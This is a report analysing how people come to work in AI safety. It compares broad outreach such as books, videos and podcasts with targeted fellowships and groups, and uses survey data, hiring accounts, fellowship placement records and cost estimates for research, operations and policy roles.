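| 80,000 Hours mixed, all seven authors broad | 106 | 160 | 160 |
| 80,000 Hours broad | 172 | 160 | 94 |
| 80,000 Hours targeted | 106 | 226 | 94 |
| 80,000 Hours 45% broad, 55% targeted | 136 | 196 | 94 |
| Singer, MacAskill and Alexander mixed | 66 | 160 | 200 |
| Singer, MacAskill, Bostrom and Ord mixed | 51 | 160 | 215 |

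Broad outreach accounts for between 12% and 40% of the mentions, and for more than targeted recruitment only if all of 80,000 Hours counts as broad. The 45% comes from *changes to the 80k podcast*, a staff post reporting that this share of the people significantly influenced by 80,000 Hours in the 2023 survey cited its podcast as an important part of that influence. It is only a rough guide to splitting the 66 mentions, because someone who cited the podcast may also have had a call with an adviser, and people who never heard the podcast may have read the website, which is also open to everyone.

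It is hard to tell whether the books count as broad AI safety outreach. Singer is best known for writing about poverty and animals, and much of MacAskill's work is about how to do good in general, so a reader who started with either may have heard about AI risk later, from someone else. Even a book about AI risk can reach readers in a fairly targeted way. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, told Bergal that someone handed him Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week at university, and it is unclear whether an evaluator should credit the book or whoever was handing out copies.

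These counts also don't account for cost. A blog that costs almost nothing to run could be better value than a conference with twice as many mentions. On the other hand, the writers in the table are the ones who succeeded, so a funder who backs an unknown writer because Yudkowsky got 37 mentions will probably be disappointed. Bergal writes that a few pieces of content have most of the influence and that most people who produce content should expect little reach, whereas programmes and events can change careers without being exceptionally good.

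### Which jobs the respondents had

The published 2023 table combines researchers with policy staff, fieldbuilders and people who had yet to choose, so it doesn't show how these groups differ. For example, if 20 of 200 researchers and 20 of 100 policy staff named a public book or video, the combined figure would be 13%, even though policy staff were twice as likely to name one.

The argument for broad outreach depends on a gap of this kind, because counting other staff as well as researchers makes outreach look more important only if the other staff credit it at a higher rate.

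*Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) came closer to answering this. It sorted respondents by the work they seemed likely to do, including technical AI work, AI policy and community-building. But the main results on influences combine all the categories, and none of those Rose explains is for operations staff. Many respondents were also young enough that their eventual work was unclear. The group was very academic: 61% had studied at one of fifteen top universities, and 68% had studied science, engineering or mathematics. The survey is therefore likely to miss people from other backgrounds, such as an events manager who became interested in AI safety through a documentary.

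Bergal also published accounts from nine people, several of them not researchers, about how they came to their present work. Rachel Weinberg tried studying AI safety, decided that research didn't interest her, and later founded The Curve, a conference for people who disagree about AI. She had entered the field through friends, started a university group and helped run retreats. Ryan Kidd, who directs the MATS fellowship, began as a participant in its pilot and joined the organizers after sending them a document on how to improve it. Aric Floyd, who hosts the AI in Context videos, credits his path to a workshop and personal invitations from people already in the field.

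Bergal chose these people herself and says that they are partly cherry-picked. Still, their cases suggest that targeted programmes, and not only broad outreach, can produce people who do work other than research. Counting only research hires would leave out Kidd when judging the fellowship, and the presenter of a video with millions of views when judging the workshops.

### Why early influences lose credit

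Suppose a nineteen-year-old student watches a video about AI risk. A year later she joins her university's AI safety group, then completes a fellowship and finds a vacancy on a job board. The employer asks where she saw the vacancy, so it credits the job board. The fellowship can count her as a successful graduate. Nobody has any reason to ask about the video, and she may have forgotten it by then.

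80,000 Hours asked employers about applicants who had come from its job board. Among the 45 employers that gave usable answers, these applicants made up about a fifth of the top candidates. This is good evidence that the board helps employers find people. But people who search a job board for AI safety vacancies already want to work in AI safety, and the employers' answers don't show why.

Asking people for their four main influences gives early ones a better chance of being counted, but it still relies on memory, and an intense week with other people is easier to remember than an article. In the nine accounts that Bergal collected, six people describe a book, blog or website near the start, but only two of them, Kidd and the Google DeepMind researcher Neel Nanda, mention it when they list what mattered most. Hobbhahn lists his early contacts, grants, MATS and the people who encouraged him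 to start Apollo, but not *Superintelligence*. Gabriel Wu, who now works at OpenAI, received Ord's book *The Precipice* as a new student at Harvard, but in his quoted answer he credits the university's AI safety group instead.

They may be right to leave the books out. Hobbhahn says that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", while he could easily have come across the argument about AI risk somewhere else. Bergal suspects that meeting people in person often makes someone take a career change seriously after a period of detached reading online. If so, the event caused the decision, but fewer interested people would have attended if nobody had written anything.

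Answers also depend on the question's format. The 2020 survey let respondents name influences freely and later gave them a list to rate. Open Philanthropy ranked first or second on measures based on the list, but thirteenth or fifteenth on those based on free answers. Local and student groups ranked fourth or seventh with the list, and first or joint first on free answers. In a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth contradicted themselves when asked to choose their top influences a second time.

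This makes the unprompted 2023 question the better one, though it doesn't remove the problem. Bergal warns that respondents knew who was asking and may have had the funder's grantees in mind, and that her team found some respondents through organizations that do this kind of recruitment. Someone found through a university group is more likely than most to name a university group. Coefficient Giving tries to correct for some of this when it uses the data, but the published percentages are uncorrected.

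Neither survey provides much evidence about people put off by outreach. Rose describes the 2020 results as mainly data about success stories, since anyone who lost interest completely would not have been invited. 80,000 Hours thinks people rarely give up on AI safety after one bad impression, but admits that such people are hard to survey. An evaluator therefore can't use these surveys to estimate the harm from a bad video or fellowship.

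### The Robert Miles stories

People in the field often say that Robert Miles's videos brought them or their colleagues into it. Three people told Marcus Abramovitch this when he was choosing weights for his comparison of YouTube channels, and a video maker who discussed the results said the same of "a large chunk" of the field. Bergal includes Miles among the creators whose content tends to work.

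Yet Miles is missing from her table, where the lowest count is five. If the table includes everything with at least five mentions, no more than four of the 329 respondents named him, or about 1%. He also barely figures in a 2020 survey of the effective altruism community by Rethink Priorities, a research organization. In one set of written answers about where people first heard of effective altruism, 17 mentioned YouTube, and 11 of those named French or Polish channels. At most six could have meant Miles, though his videos are about AI and the survey was about effective altruism.

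The stories and the surveys don't necessarily conflict. Miles may have been the first contact for many people who later named a university group or a fellowship as more important. A few people may also have told the story often, or it may circulate mostly among people who know other video makers. The 2023 figures are good evidence against the claim that a large share of the field regarded Miles as a main influence, but they can't show whether many people first heard about AI risk from him.

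Even 1% might not be a poor result. The field had an estimated 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025, so 1% would be eleven people. By Miles's own account, his channel had received about $300,000 over the years, or roughly $27,000 for each of the eleven. This is only an illustration, because the respondents weren't a random sample of the field, but it shows that a channel can be cost-effective even if it is missing from a list of leading influences.

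### Newcomers since 2023

The 2023 survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, before the AI in Context videos and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Bergal says that many more people entered the field through effective altruism before 2023, and that newcomers now more often encounter AI safety directly. Some of the influences named most often, including the conferences and the works of Singer and MacAskill, belong largely to the effective altruism route.

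Survey evidence of this kind goes out of date quickly, as the figures for podcasts show. Only about 2% of respondents to Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey first came across effective altruism or related ideas through a podcast, but half of all respondents had first come across those ideas by 2015. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, podcasts accounted for 15.2% of first contacts among people who became involved in effective altruism that year, close behind personal contacts (17.1%) and 80,000 Hours (16.5%). Of the podcast answers, 59% referred to Sam Harris, who makes a general-interest show, so he had apparently introduced about one in eleven of these newcomers to effective altruism. The survey can't show how many of them went on to work on AI.

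Results from the videos and books of 2025 may take time to appear. People in the 2020 survey typically came to the attention of the funder's advisers two to four years after first hearing of the ideas. At that pace, many people who started with a 2025 video would show up between 2027 and 2029. But a commenter on Bergal's post wrote that people often do useful work within a year of getting involved, so it should already be possible to find some of them.

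BlueDot Impact runs AI safety courses, which newcomers apply to before they have jobs in the field. According to an 80,000 Hours article, the courses have reached over 7,000 people, almost 1,000 of whom now work full time in the field. The article suggests that if a course made each of these workers 10% more likely to join, BlueDot would be responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The 10% is an assumption, and the totals don't separate researchers from other staff or show what led people to apply. The article also puts the whole field at "over a thousand" people in 2025, so either most of the field has taken a BlueDot course or the two figures are based on different definitions of the field.

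### The question that would settle it

A useful survey would start with everyone who took up an AI safety job in a given year, including finance and events staff, and record what each was hired to do. It would then ask two questions:

1. What first made you take the risks of AI seriously, and when?
2. If you had never come across it, how likely is it that you would be doing this kind of work today?

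It would repeat the second question for any fellowship, course or group the person had joined. The 2020 survey included a question about whether another event would have had a similar effect, so respondents can at least attempt an answer. A funder needs those answers split by job, along with the cost of each influence.

People are poor judges of what they would otherwise have done, and new employees have good reason to say they would have entered the field anyway. Fellowships and employers could reduce memory errors by asking applicants how they first encountered AI safety when they apply, then checking a year later who had found work in the field, including those they turned down. This would also show whether people who came from a video get hired as often as people who came from a university group. Counting only first contacts can make an outreach campaign look successful even if few of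 the applicants it produces are hired.

The survey would also have to reach people outside AI safety organizations, such as a legislator's aide who kept her job but began to spend half her week on AI. Donors would need a separate survey, which recipients could run by asking each new donor the same two questions. Hiring and donation records would not identify people whose only contribution is their vote, and asking them what first made them worry about AI would not show whether it changed how they voted.

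## Hiring evidence on operations staff and fieldbuilders

Broad outreach can supply operations staff and fieldbuilders only if organizations have jobs for them and will hire people who arrive that way. Many people in the field say good candidates for these jobs are very hard to find, yet experienced professionals have spent months applying without success.

### How large the shortage is

The most detailed account of the shortage is *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, published in April 2026 by Kairos, a nonprofit that trains newcomers to AI safety, and Constellation, which runs a shared workspace for the field in Berkeley. They expected around 20 research fellowships to train 2,000 to 2,500 people that year. They counted seven programmes for other kinds of work, with about 300 fellows in total.

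Hardly any of the 300 are training for operations. The seven programmes are for journalists, founders of new organizations, communicators, policy staff in Washington and Brussels, and students who run university groups. Only Pathfinder, Kairos's programme for university organizers, trains fieldbuilders, but most of its fellows want to be researchers. Kairos and Constellation estimate that Pathfinder and a few places on another fellowship, Astra, lead to five to ten fieldbuilding hires a year.

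These numbers show where the field has put its training effort. They don't show where it lacks staff, because some roles, such as finance manager, don't require an AI safety fellowship. The research figure also counts places rather than people, and some people take several fellowships in a row because they can't find a job. That figure, 2,000 or more, is about twice the estimated size of the whole field in 2025, so the imbalance could mean too many research trainees as easily as too few of everyone else.

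Hiring results are better evidence. According to Kairos and Constellation, research vacancies attract dozens of qualified applicants, while non-research vacancies often attract hundreds of applicants, of whom zero to five meet the core requirements: commitment to the mission, knowledge of the field and general competence. A footnote limits the claim to jobs that require more knowledge of AI safety than a BlueDot course provides. The figure therefore describes jobs whose requirements already exclude most outsiders, and more applicants would qualify if employers required less knowledge.

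Kairos and Constellation drew on two years of running training programmes, their own hiring, and conversations with about 30 senior leaders. They didn't name the employers, so nobody else can check the numbers. They also had something to gain from reporting a shortage, because the post invited applications to the Generator Residency, their new programme for generalists. But organisations that had found a real shortage would also be likely to start a programme to fix it.

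Interviews with a handful of organizations in 2026 gave a more mixed picture. One participant, who matches candidates with employers, said about half the roles they match people to in a year are operations jobs in AI safety or similar jobs. But someone at a small, established research organization said finding generalists was not among its main problems, since a referral had met its latest need for one. Employers with good contacts may not notice a shortage that stops newer organizations from growing.

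Kairos and Constellation also say, based on anecdotal evidence, that research fellows rarely move into other kinds of work. Clay had the opposite impression, that many people now in policy, advocacy or management first entered the field by being selected as researchers. If Kairos and Constellation are right, targeted recruitment through research fellowships adds few generalists, and outreach would need to produce only a few to add more.

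### Hard and soft operations

Kairos and Constellation divide operations work into two kinds. "Hard ops" covers finance, law and human resources, where expertise matters most and an experienced outsider can usually do the job. "Soft ops" covers running programmes, managing talent and other generalist work. They think soft ops requires a detailed understanding of the field, because someone without it would miss valuable opportunities.

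Apollo Research hired its people and operations manager, Joping Chai, from outside AI safety. She had worked in consulting, online retail and Singapore's civil service, according to the announcement for *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, a panel on how to enter the field. The announcement also says that hiring depends mostly on referrals and familiarity with the field, so she may be an exception.

A mass audience includes many accountants and lawyers, but an employer can also reach them with an ordinary job advertisement. A video that inspires an accountant to apply therefore adds little, unless she accepts a lower salary or stays longer because she cares about the work.

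Good candidates for soft ops are scarcer, so each one is worth more. But viewers can't learn from a video what each organization is short of or which projects are worth running. Learning that takes months of contact with the field, which someone has to provide. Outreach alone therefore helps least with the jobs that employers find hardest to fill.

Senior posts are the most promising exception. Employers looking for a head of operations tend to find either committed juniors or experienced people with no attachment to the cause. University groups rarely reach people in mid-career, but popular books and podcasts do, and they might persuade an experienced manager to care about the cause, though she would still have to learn how the field works.

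People disagree about how long it takes a new hire to learn enough about AI safety. Several of the employers interviewed thought a competent senior professional could do it in weeks. One organization hired someone with no AI safety experience to deal with outside institutions. That person picked up the subject in weeks and made the organization much more efficient. A reader who used to run an AI safety group in Australia and New Zealand doubted that weeks would be enough without a lot of individual mentoring. The employers were split over research managers, whose work is closer to the technical subject.

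### What applicants and employers reported

In a second round, the interviewers spoke to 18 professionals trying to enter AI safety and 7 organization leaders or recruitment specialists. The professionals averaged 15 years' experience, in fields such as law, government, health care and communications. Some interviewees thought that public discussion of AI risk was reaching many more people like them. They also pointed to job losses in government, charities and large technology companies, so broad outreach can't account for all the new applicants.

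One organization received 670 applications for a special-projects job. A hiring manager said at least 20 candidates in each round looked ready to advance. Yet jobs stayed open for months, and one senior applicant went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team.

The figure of twenty promising candidates a round is consistent with Kairos and Constellation's figure of zero to five because the two describe different stages, and looking ready to advance is a lower bar than meeting every core requirement. Another organization found that applicants with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. A round could easily begin with 670 applications, produce 20 good CVs and end with two or three people worth hiring.

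Both figures count applicants per vacancy, but the valuation model uses absorption, the share of candidates who get hired. Suppose the same twenty good candidates apply to ten organizations, and each organization hires a different one. Half the candidates get jobs, although every employer turned away nineteen out of twenty. In the earlier worked example, for outreach to match the fellowship, organizations had to hire between 72% and 80% of the non-researchers it produced. Measuring the real rate would require following individual candidates across employers, and none of these accounts includes that data.

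The interviews also overrepresent disappointed people. Most of the 18 professionals got in touch after the interviewers published an article about the hiring problem, and someone who had found a job quickly had less reason to respond. The interviewers were also generalists funding their own move into the field, and they didn't separate people who had found work from those still looking.

### Why jobs stay open

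The simplest explanation is that applicants don't know enough about AI safety. Someone who runs educational programmes commented on *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* that they too had struggled to hire outsiders, because knowledge of the field mattered so much. They found many of their best staff by watching which volunteers got things done. Lack of knowledge probably explains many rejections in programme management, but it is a poor explanation for unfilled finance jobs. The senior outsider also learned the subject in weeks, which suggests that some employers overestimate the obstacle.

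Employers may also be bad at judging experience from elsewhere. Three organizations told the interviewers they found outside credentials hard to assess. Five people involved in hiring described questions about values that in practice tested whether candidates had attended the right events or knew the vocabulary. A reader with more than 20 years in public health said several people had told her that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety work, though her job had regularly involved making decisions with too little information. One candidate with a decade in product management was advised to build something to show initiative, but nobody could say what would count.

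A work test should help here, since it measures skill directly and some applicants' CVs looked better than their work. Most of the employers interviewed relied on one for operations jobs. But a test's usefulness depends on its design, and one candidate was tested on different skills from those in the job description.

Seven of the professionals thought employers were too cautious. Some had heard of organizations that would rather leave a job open than risk hiring the wrong person. Whether that is a mistake depends on how much value an employer loses by waiting compared with risking a bad hire. In an invented example, suppose a good hire adds 10 units of value a month, and a bad one does 20 units of harm a month for three months before leaving. An employer who waits six months for a candidate certain to be good loses 60 units.

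An employer who hires at once and chooses badly loses 150 units. The first three months account for 90, because the hire does 20 units of harm a month instead of 10 units of good, and the six months spent finding a replacement account for the other 60. Hiring at once is better when the chance of a bad hire is below 40%. That threshold falls quickly if a bad hire could do lasting damage, for example by losing control of the accounts, so caution makes more sense for a first head of finance than for a junior events organizer. A commenter who had worked in regulated financial services said that firms there accept some bad hires as a normal part of business and worry more about leaving jobs open.

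The remedy depends on which explanation is right. A course helps people who know too little about the field, and a shared test helps people whose experience employers can't judge. Neither helps much if employers are unwilling to take a risk. Data on how rejected candidates performed in similar jobs elsewhere would be the best way to tell the explanations apart, but nobody appears to have published any.

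There may also be too few paid jobs. One commenter on *Experience of a generalist transitioning into AI safety* (2026), an account by a web designer trying to enter the field, wrote that there was plainly too much supply and too little money and demand. Another argued that applicants wouldn't need months of unpaid work if demand for generalists were really huge.

Kairos (2026) announced in September that it had raised $50 million for two years from Coefficient Giving and was hiring for ten roles. Its generalists start at $105,000 to $145,000, or up to $200,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area. It had grown from three people in January to twelve, so a determined employer can fill such jobs fairly quickly. However, these jobs mostly involve recruiting, training and supporting other newcomers. Demand for fieldbuilders therefore depends partly on how many people outreach brings in, and on whether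 funders want to pay to train and support them.

### What more applicants would add

Emily Marais, a web designer, was already worried about AI's effect on her work when she came across the AI in Context video about *AI 2027* in late 2025. Marais (2026) writes in *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* that the video left her "immediately gripped" by the risk to humanity. She took an introductory course on effective altruism, sought careers advice, volunteered for two AI safety organizations and went to a conference. After six months she had some promising leads but no paid contract.

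In that time, Marais volunteered for two organizations. She redesigned one's events page, which she had yet to build, and rebuilt the other's website so that it would cost less to host and persuade more visitors to act. Both projects were almost finished, but a count of hires would miss them. Marais supported herself through her commercial work. The video helped the field in her case because she could afford to volunteer, which many viewers couldn't.

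Others stop trying, or contribute without being hired. Seven of the 18 professionals interviewed said that continuing no longer felt sustainable. Five had started their own projects, such as consultancies or paid services, and three were considering it. Those projects might be useful, but one interviewee worried that they would lead to many disconnected efforts while promising organizations lacked the people to grow.

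If the number of jobs and the way employers choose people stay the same, broader outreach mainly produces more applications. At five minutes each, 670 applications take about 56 hours to read. If a popular documentary doubled that number, the employer would spend another 56 hours reading and still hire one person. That person might be slightly better, but an overworked manager who gives each CV 30 seconds, as one interviewee reported, could easily miss the best candidate.

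Applicants spend most of the time that goes into a hiring round. The interviewers give the example of 500 people who each spend four hours applying for one job, or 2,000 hours in total. Even if nine in ten applications were produced with AI tools and little care or effort, the other 50 would still take 200 hours. AI tools have also made screening harder by helping applicants tailor a CV so closely to the advertisement that it reveals little about them. One recruiter called such applicants and found that they couldn't talk about the experience they had listed.

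Kairos's research training programme, SPAR, received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Kairos says that many of the additional applications were weaker, but the number of strong ones also rose, though more slowly. It expects to accept well over 500 people, but even 600 would be only one in ten applicants.

This is good evidence that public attention can increase the supply of strong candidates. It is weaker evidence that outreach can, because many applicants said their interest came from events such as the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model or the hacking incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SPAR also trains mostly researchers. Still, Kairos responded to the extra interest by automating much of its screening and running workshops more often, which created some extra places, whereas an employer with one vacancy can't add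 places in this way.

### Programmes that turn interest into staff

The Generator Residency is the most direct attempt to turn interested generalists into employees. Its first cohort of 27 came to Berkeley in the summer of 2026 for about three months. The program offered each resident $6,000 a month plus housing and travel, according to its listing on the Effective Altruism opportunities page. Residents proposed projects and carried them out with advice from experienced people, or worked directly for an organization.

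Several residents did work that employers say they can't find people for. One worked as chief of staff to the founder of a new organization, wrote job descriptions and set up its hiring system. Another worked on recruiting and strategy at METR, which evaluates AI systems. A third interviewed more than ten managers in the field about their difficulties and piloted workshops on managing people. Two others organized a three-day event in September for experienced professionals considering a move into AI safety. This work benefited organizations whether or not the residents later found jobs.

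Kairos and Constellation hope to place most job-seeking residents in full-time roles within twelve months of the programme's end, or by late August 2027. Kairos's September announcement includes no placement figures for the residency. That month, Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed a job leading future rounds "from recruiting through placement", so Kairos plans to continue the residency, but it decided this well before it could know how many residents would find lasting work.

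The cost per placement will probably be substantial. Three months of stipends come to $18,000 a person, or $486,000 for the cohort. If all 27 want jobs and 14 get them, stipends will have cost about $35,000 per placement, before housing, travel, project budgets and staff. Some of the 14 would have found work without the residency, which raises the cost per additional worker. That could still be a bargain if organizations can't find anyone else, since they pay a generalist several times as much each year.

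A high placement rate wouldn't necessarily mean that the residency can place people who come in through a video. In a reply under the April post, someone apparently from the residency's team said its outreach had focused intensely on organizers of effective altruism and AI safety groups. Someone who has run such a group for two years already knows the field and has references from people in it. Marais, who has less of both advantages, said she would love to see opportunities that don't require moving away for months.

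Kairos identified around 80 people who took part in its older programmes and later entered full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations. It says in a job advertisement that it has trained more than 1,000 people, so the placement rate would be at most about 8%. This rate probably understates its eventual success, because some participants are still students and others finished only recently. Kairos also used a fairly strict definition of an AI safety job and checked each case by hand. It believes that a large share of the 80 owe their careers mainly to its programmes, but it has no comparison group. The figure doesn't distinguish researchers from generalists, and most of the participants were training for research.

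Khire, yix and colleagues (2026) report in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* that more than 15 members of the university group moved into AI safety roles in a single academic year, which they describe as an outlier. Like Kairos's larger total, this number covers AI safety roles in general, so we can't tell from it whether a targeted programme is any better than a podcast at producing events managers.

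Kairos now considers short, in-person workshops the best method it knows for getting people who have already heard about AI safety to work on it full-time. It expected to run six between June and November 2026, with about 30 people at each. If Kairos is right, workshops would also raise the return on outreach. But Kairos is judging its own program and hasn't published a conversion rate, so a funder can't yet quantify the effect.

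Newer efforts are smaller and less certain. MATS has added a track for founders and fieldbuilders. In London, Gen Stream is a pilot for early-career generalists, and its organizers warn that a cohort may not run if they don't find enough suitable people. Some career changers find jobs without a programme built for them, though nobody knows how many similar people try for a year and fail. *15 Unconventional Ways I Used My Generalist Background* is by a former school principal who found a full-time AI safety job in about a year, after earlier work in evaluation and consulting.

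Employers could also keep more of the people they already attract. One mid-career professional at a charitable foundation had been vaguely aware of AI safety for years, but took it seriously only after seeing a Coefficient Giving job advertisement on LinkedIn. Coefficient Giving sent a detailed and friendly rejection with no links to courses or careers advice. A former classmate who worked there sent such links, and the applicant later completed a BlueDot course, saying this would otherwise have been very unlikely. Adding the links to every rejection letter would cost almost nothing. Short paid contracts would cost more, but they would let employers see an outsider's work before offering a permanent job, and would pay people like Marais for work they now do for free.

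## Career records of policy staff

Published records of policy careers come mostly from fellowships, which train people for policy jobs and often pay their salaries for the first six months or a year. These records leave out people such as a legislator's aide who keeps her job and starts to spend more time on AI.

### What policy staff do

In the US Congress, the number of subjects an aide covers depends on whether she works for one member or for a committee. A member's office is small, so each aide covers many subjects. TechCongress, a nonprofit that places technologists in congressional offices, lists its placements in *Where They're Serving*. One 2026 fellow handles technology, energy, the environment, financial services, trade and education for a Tennessee congressman, while a fellow on the House Judiciary Committee's minority staff handles only AI, intellectual property, antitrust and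 surveillance. Both write memos, meet lobbyists, comment on bills and suggest questions for hearings, but the congressman's aide can spend only a small part of the week on AI.

Agency staff turn laws into detailed rules and apply them. An official in the European Commission's AI Office, for example, might check whether a company has assessed its model's risks as the EU's AI Act requires.

Think tanks develop proposals and take them to officials. GovAI, which does research on AI governance and trains people for it, describes in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) a forecast of how many AI models will pass various thresholds of training computation by 2028. The forecast is useful to lawmakers who want to regulate models above a threshold, but someone has to explain it to them. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* lists "policy engagement professionals" among the most in-demand roles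 in AI governance.

Advocacy groups press for particular measures. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who runs government affairs at the AI Policy Network, has done so partly by speaking to congressional committees.

A count of research hires already includes some policy staff, because it covers policy research. It includes a think tank fellow who writes reports, but not the colleague who takes them to Congress. Placement records usually combine the two roles, so they overstate how many policy staff the count misses.

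Policy jobs require knowledge of how institutions work and contacts in more than one party. A fellow quoted in TechCongress' *Fellowship Recruitment and Selections* describes Congress as "hundreds of small businesses" and advises newcomers to start building a network at once. Most of the work is in a capital, usually Washington or Brussels, and some posts require citizenship, a security clearance, or a degree in law or policy. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) lists US citizenship as a requirement and a current or past clearance as an advantage. TechCongress fellows need no clearance, according to the programme's *Application & Fellowship Resources*.

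These conditions reduce the number of a video's viewers who could become policy staff. A viewer in Manila can do research for any organization in the world that will hire her, but she can't work in the White House. A million views spread around the world will produce fewer potential American policy staff than a million views in Washington's suburbs.

### What the fellowships report

By one count from April 2026, 15 to 20 fellowships in the AI safety community prepare people for governance and policy work. Together they produce graduates in the mid-hundreds a year, though this figure is an acknowledged guess. That is far fewer than the 2,000 or more places on research fellowships, but far more than operations, which has hardly any programmes of its own.

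The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit, places people who know about AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in federal agencies, Congress and think tanks. Its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026) gives its cohort sizes, and the call for applicants in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) gives its record of later jobs. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) gives comparable figures for Congress. The Talos Network trains people for AI policy work in Europe, and GovAI runs three-month fellowships in London and Washington.

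| Programme | Fellows | Later jobs, by the programme's own account |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | More than 80 since 2022, plus 35 in 2026 | Over 90% of alumni took full-time jobs in policy or government |
| TechCongress | 130 by the end of 2025 | 35 became congressional staff; over two-thirds of fellows stay in the public sector |
| Talos | 83 alumni from 2022 to 2025 | 58 (70%) moved into work on advanced AI policy and safety |
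| GovAI | 74 in 2025 | Destinations included the US Senate, the UK AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind |

These rates are high, but they measure different things, so they are not a sound basis for ranking the programmes. Horizon's 90% covers any job in policy or government, so it includes an alumna who now works on vaccine supply. Talos counts only work on AI, but that includes think tank research. TechCongress's 35 excludes anyone who went to an agency.

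The placement rates also don't show what difference the programmes made, and wouldn't even if they were 100%. While a fellow is on a placement, the host usually gets a worker it isn't paying for, so most of her work probably wouldn't have been done otherwise. That is less likely once she takes a permanent post. A reader of one of Talos's funding appeals asked whether its fellows do more to reduce extinction risk than the people employers would have hired instead.

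Costs allow a rough comparison with outreach. In 2025 the Talos Network was raising about $2.9 million for an annual budget that would train 35 to 40 fellows. If 70% of them go on to work in the field, the cost is about $110,000 for each person who does. The AI in Context video about *AI 2027* cost about $160,000, so it would match Talos if it led one and a half people into similar work, or one person for every six million views. Talos's plans for 2026 are cheaper per fellow, with about 50 fellows on a budget of €2.5 million, and the video would need to lead about two people into such work to match them.

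To match Talos on cost, the video would need to bring only one or two people into the field from 8.9 million views. But many viewers who enter the field would also need a fellowship, and a fair comparison would add that to the video's cost. Talos's budget also pays for months of useful policy work during placements. Both figures include people who would have entered the field anyway.

### Newcomers who apply for a fellowship

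A popular book might prompt a young lawyer or engineer to apply for one of these programmes, but that can add to the number of policy staff only if the programme has room.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service received well over 1,000 applications for its latest fellowship round, according to *Program Director (Talent)*, its advertisement for someone to run recruitment. If that round produced the 2026 cohort of 35, about one applicant in thirty got in. Horizon also said in January that its biggest obstacle to growth was a shortage of its own staff. A video that doubled applications wouldn't increase the number of places.

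By contrast, at least a few governance fellowships have accepted fewer people than they had room for, despite plenty of applications, probably because too few applicants met the standard. One more good applicant to these programmes means one more fellow, so outreach is worth much more to them than to Horizon, provided it reaches people who meet the standard.

Horizon's own recruiting is mostly targeted. It keeps a database of hundreds of organizations and individuals whom it asks for promising names, and treats podcasts, newsletters and social media advertisements as experiments. The new recruitment director was also expected to work out which sources produce the best applicants. That analysis would help compare podcasts with personal referrals, but it would miss earlier influences, such as podcasts an applicant heard before her professor suggested Horizon.

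The best argument for broad reach here is that suitable people come from unexpected backgrounds. Khan (2026), in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*, recalls that the programme first looked for people with science and engineering backgrounds, then began to take journalists, geneticists, public health researchers and economists. Many fellows arrive with no experience of government, and people like them often assume that they can't apply. A bestselling book can reach geneticists who would make good legislative aides, even though nobody has a list of them.

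Horizon doesn't require policy experience, but it expects applicants to know their area of technology well, whether from a job, a degree or serious independent study. It places junior fellows, who typically have less than three years of work experience, only at think tanks. Some recent graduates inspired by a video may therefore start in policy research, where a count of research hires would already include them.

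### People who already work in government

An official who takes up AI mid-career already knows the procedures and the people, lives in the right city and may hold a security clearance. Newcomers find these advantages the hardest to get. She lacks knowledge of AI, but a good course can teach her much of it.

Imperial Policy Forum's *From Theory to Practice* describes a 2025 fellowship course at Imperial College London for 20 British civil servants. When an organizer knows who handles AI in a ministry, inviting them to a course like this works better than a video, because the organizer can choose the right people, answer their questions and keep in touch afterwards. Some of the right people in Congress are also easy to find, since TechCongress publishes its former fellows' names and portfolios.

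Broad outreach is better than briefings at reaching officials whom nobody would think to invite. A trade negotiator or hospital inspector, for example, might read a book about AI risk and later notice where it affects her work. This could be one of the larger benefits of outreach, though it would not appear in placement records.

Some officials move into AI policy from other government work. Calvin Duff spent ten years in the British Foreign Office, including a posting as vice consul in Hong Kong, then took a GovAI fellowship. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, lists him as a senior fellow in *2026 AI Policy Fellows*. He had built neural networks at a NASA research centre before he became a diplomat, so he may not have needed a popular introduction to AI.

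People in the field often report a need for political operators who have spent years getting bills passed or agencies to act. The public evidence for this need is thin, and part of it rests on unpublished data. The pay that programmes offer is more persuasive evidence. Horizon's Rapid Response Fellowship, which Ogar describes as a way to put people with relevant experience into executive branch offices quickly, offers at least $250,000 to senior fellows, who typically have 10 to 15 years' experience or more.

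Fellowships have recently started to target experienced professionals, so the argument that only mass media reaches them is now much weaker. Horizon's main fellowship has added a senior level for the 2027 cohort, typically for people with at least 12 years' experience, and Talos planned a 2026 programme for those with ten or more. Neither has had time to build a track record.

Popular media can still help fill these places. A 45-year-old former chief of staff might well listen to podcasts on her way to work, but a call from a trusted former colleague would probably do more to make her change jobs, and experienced people in Washington tend to know one another. The podcast may matter mainly by making her willing to take the call. Its effect would be hard to separate from that of the news, though. According to Horizon's announcement of the Rapid Response Fellowship, the newest AI models themselves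 have drawn public attention to security.

### Officials and legislators in the audience

Outreach can also reach decision-makers. The clearest case among popular works is *AI 2027*, which Vice President JD Vance mentioned by name, as Marcus recalls in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*.

Online commentators disagreed about what this achieved. One thought the scenario had failed because Vance still thought a pause in AI development might hurt America in a race with China. Another replied that Vance hadn't dismissed a pause outright, and that getting a vice president to mention one over fears of losing control of AI was an immense success for a single piece of writing. The second view seems fairer as a judgement of the scenario's reach, but Vance's remark was not a policy decision. To credit *AI 2027* with a change in policy, an evaluator would need to know what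 Vance went on to advise and whether he would have advised it anyway.

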